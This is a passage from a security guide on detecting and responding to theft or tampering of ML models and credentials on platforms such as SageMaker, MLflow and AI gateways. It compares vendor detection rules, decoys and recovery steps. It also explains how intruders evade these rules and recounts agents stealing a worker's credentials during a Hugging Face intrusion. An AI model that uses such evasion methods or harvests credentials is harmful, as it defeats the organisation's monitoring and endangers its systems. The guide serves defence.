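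No single action in the table is suspicious, so the rules depend on the combination. This also makes the rules fairly easy to avoid. An intruder could wait a day between looking up the model and downloading it, find its location in a notebook and never list the models, or change addresses. The intruder who entered through marimo in May spread 12 requests over 11 addresses, which would have defeated a rule that groups actions by address.

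Hawkins's rule for Azure ML flags anyone who reads the records of a model and its storage, then downloads and uploads files. For MLflow, he suggests searching the log for the name of IBM's tool, for model look-ups and for downloads. The first search finds only intruders who use that tool without hiding its name. The other two also match normal use of the registry, so they are more useful for investigating an intrusion than discovering one.

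### An honest data scientist who triggers the rules

Suppose the bank keeps its fraud model in SageMaker and lets data scientists upload files themselves. On Tuesday, a data scientist investigating complaints about blocked payments lists the models, looks up the current version and downloads it. That afternoon, she uploads a corrected version. She has triggered the rules for both theft and replacement by doing her job. On Sunday, an intruder using a key stolen from her does the same things and triggers the same rules.

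| Evidence | Data scientist | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The bank's notebook platform | A hosting company the bank doesn't use |
| Timing | 09:10 to 16:40 on Tuesday | 02:14 to 02:19 on Sunday |
| Release record | A colleague approved the new version | No entry |

The source address is the quickest thing to check, but an intruder working from a user's notebook will have the same address as the user. Timing is weaker evidence. Actions completed within five minutes suggest an automated attack, but the user's own scripts may be just as fast. Activity on a Sunday may also be legitimate, since people with deadlines work on weekends.

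The release record is the best way to tell the two uploads apart because the intruder can't get an approval without a second person's account. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* likewise advises checking who imported a model, what address they used and where the file came from. It allows companies to exempt approved pipelines, which would save a lot of work. But IBM's testers got their code to run by altering a training project, so an intruder may be acting through an approved pipeline.

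An alert about model theft is harder to resolve than one about model replacement, because a download has no release record to check. The investigator may have to ask the data scientist whether she downloaded the model, and should do so by phone because an intruder with her account could answer an email.

Asking about every alert would soon become impractical. Suppose a bank has 20 data scientists and each triggers a rule meant to detect theft twice a week. The bank would get about 2,000 alerts in a 50-week working year, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. If 95% of the alerts come from the notebook platform and the bank ignores those, one person can easily handle the remaining 100, but the bank would miss a thief who had taken over a notebook. These figures are invented, and a real company would have to count its own alerts before deciding what to ignore.

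Another kind of rule compares the number of downloads with the usual number. Splunk's *AWS Exfiltration via Anomalous GetObject API Activity* describes one that counts downloads in ten-minute periods. It could catch an intruder who copies a whole bucket, but it might miss the theft of a valuable model if the model is a single file.

### Why Elastic doesn't trust a whole process tree

When one program starts another, security software records the first as the parent. A parent and all the programs it starts, directly or indirectly, form a process tree. A security team that gets too many alarms from a training program may be tempted to exempt that program's whole tree.

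In its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic argues against exempting a worker's process tree from monitoring. The agents' first commands ran inside a legitimate dataset worker, so any processes they started would have belonged to that worker's tree, and the exemption would have covered the attack too.

Elastic recommends silencing only specific noisy actions, such as repeated package installations on a machine that builds software. Four kinds of alarm should stay on even if the parent is an approved program:

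- a worker or web service starts a command shell, a downloader or a program that decodes hidden data
- a program collects credentials from environment variables or files
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to read cluster secrets
- a newly created program or an AI tool contacts an unusual address, often after encoding data or splitting it into pieces

The third alarm needs records from the cloud account and the cluster, because the thief may use the credentials on another computer. Elastic suggests looking for a key's first use from a new address, a token used from several addresses, and accounts that suddenly start checking their own permissions.

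Elastic considers sequences of actions useful but easier to evade than a single lasting sign of an attack. This is a fair criticism of IBM's rules, but Elastic's approach works better for credentials than for models. A dataset worker rarely needs to search its environment for passwords, whereas a data scientist routinely downloads models. To detect model theft, a company may have to look for a combination of actions.

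### Microsoft's linked signs

Microsoft also warns that a single match may come from an administrator's normal work. It advises linking three signs: an AI service unexpectedly starts a shell or a similar program, that program looks for secrets, and data leaves the machine. An administrator repairing the bank's AI gateway might well open a shell and read its settings, but would seldom send them to an unfamiliar address.

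All three signs were present on the LiteLLM gateway. On Kestra, a shell is weaker evidence because the software is meant to run commands, so the owner would have to rely more on signs such as the use of Docker to read other containers' settings. On RAGFlow, the intruder's code stole keys from inside the application without starting a new program each time, so once it was in place, the owner could have noticed only the altered application files or the outgoing connections.

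At Hugging Face, the agents obtained the worker's environment variables before they ran any code on it. A rule linking a shell to secret access would have missed this, though the agents' later use of the credentials could have raised an alarm. A company can keep Elastic's individual alarms and use Microsoft's combination to decide when to wake someone. Someone should still review the individual alarms the next day, since an intruder may never trigger the full combination.

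IBM, Elastic and Microsoft give no detection rates or false-alarm rates for these rules. Microsoft says only that some of its searches are "low-FP", meaning they should produce few false positives. Elastic demonstrated its alert-sorting tool by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data, which doesn't measure how the tool would perform among a company's normal records.

The bank could measure both rates itself. To estimate false alarms, it could run a rule on three months of old logs and investigate a sample of the matches. It could then repeat IBM's attacks on a test system and count how many the rule catches. It could vary the addresses and the time between steps, since using IBM's tool exactly as published would make the rule look better than it is.

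### Decoy credentials and models

A decoy credential is a password or key that no person or program needs. The company leaves it where an intruder is likely to search and raises an alarm if anyone uses it. Legitimate work should never trigger this alarm, so it avoids the many false alarms that IBM's rules produce.

The bank could put a decoy Amazon key among a notebook's environment variables and a decoy tracker password on a file share. Neither should give access to anything real. The bank must also make sure that attempts to use them are logged and set off an alarm that reaches someone, even at the weekend.

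Sysdig's honeypots provide some evidence that intruders use decoy credentials. One attacker found a database login in a marimo server's environment and used it on a decoy database. But everything on those servers was bait, while a real notebook may also hold genuine credentials. An intruder might use one of those first and do the damage before trying the decoy, or might steal the decoy and sell it without testing it.

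A decoy model is a registry entry with a tempting name and a file that no application uses. If someone downloads the file, the bank has a good reason to investigate. Detecting the download requires the storage log, which is off by default. The decoy would probably catch an intruder who copies every model, but could miss one who goes straight to the version labelled "champion".

Backup programs and curious employees can set off false alarms by opening the decoy file. The bank can exempt the backup program's own account for that file, but it should not exempt everything that runs on the same machine. It also has to keep the decoy out of automated deployment and tell a few people what it is, so that nobody puts it into service by mistake.

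### The order of response

When the bank confirms an intrusion, it should first isolate the affected machine by cutting its network connections. Switching the machine off or deleting a Pod would destroy the contents of memory, including programs the intruder never saved to disk.

The second step is to preserve the logs, along with copies of the machine's disk and, if possible, its memory. Amazon's free log history covers only 90 days, so old entries can disappear during the investigation. If the bank already sends its logs to a separate account, this step takes little time.

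Next, the bank should revoke the credentials the intruder could have read, including those in environment variables, settings files and notebooks, and end any open sessions. Isolating the machine doesn't stop someone who has copied a key to their own computer. If the logs show a stolen key in use, the bank should revoke it at the same time as it isolates the machine.

The bank should then rebuild the system from a trusted copy and fix the flaw or setting that let the intruder in. Cleaning the old machine is riskier because the intruder may have left several ways back in. In Microsoft's cases, these included added SSH keys, scheduled tasks and altered start-up files. The bank must also check settings stored outside the machine, because a new SageMaker notebook with the old start-up script would run the intruder's commands again.

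New keys should go only into the rebuilt system, since RAGFlow's altered code would have captured any that users entered before the rebuild. The chatbot may therefore be unavailable from when its old key is cancelled until the rebuild is finished.

Finally, the bank has to check every model that changed after the earliest sign of the intrusion, rather than the first alarm. On the RAGFlow server, the first suspicious connection came several days before the intruder ran any code. The storage log lists the files uploaded in that period, and the bank can compare their fingerprints with those in its release records. It must do this without loading any pickle files.

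Matching fingerprints aren't enough to clear models trained during the intrusion, because the intruder may have altered the training code before the bank approved those models. Suppose the fraud model retrains every night and the bank discovers the intruder after ten nights. If the code's history shows an unauthorised change just before the fourth night's training, the last seven versions are suspect. The bank should go back to a version from before the intrusion while it checks the training data. If the data is intact, it can then retrain the model with clean code.
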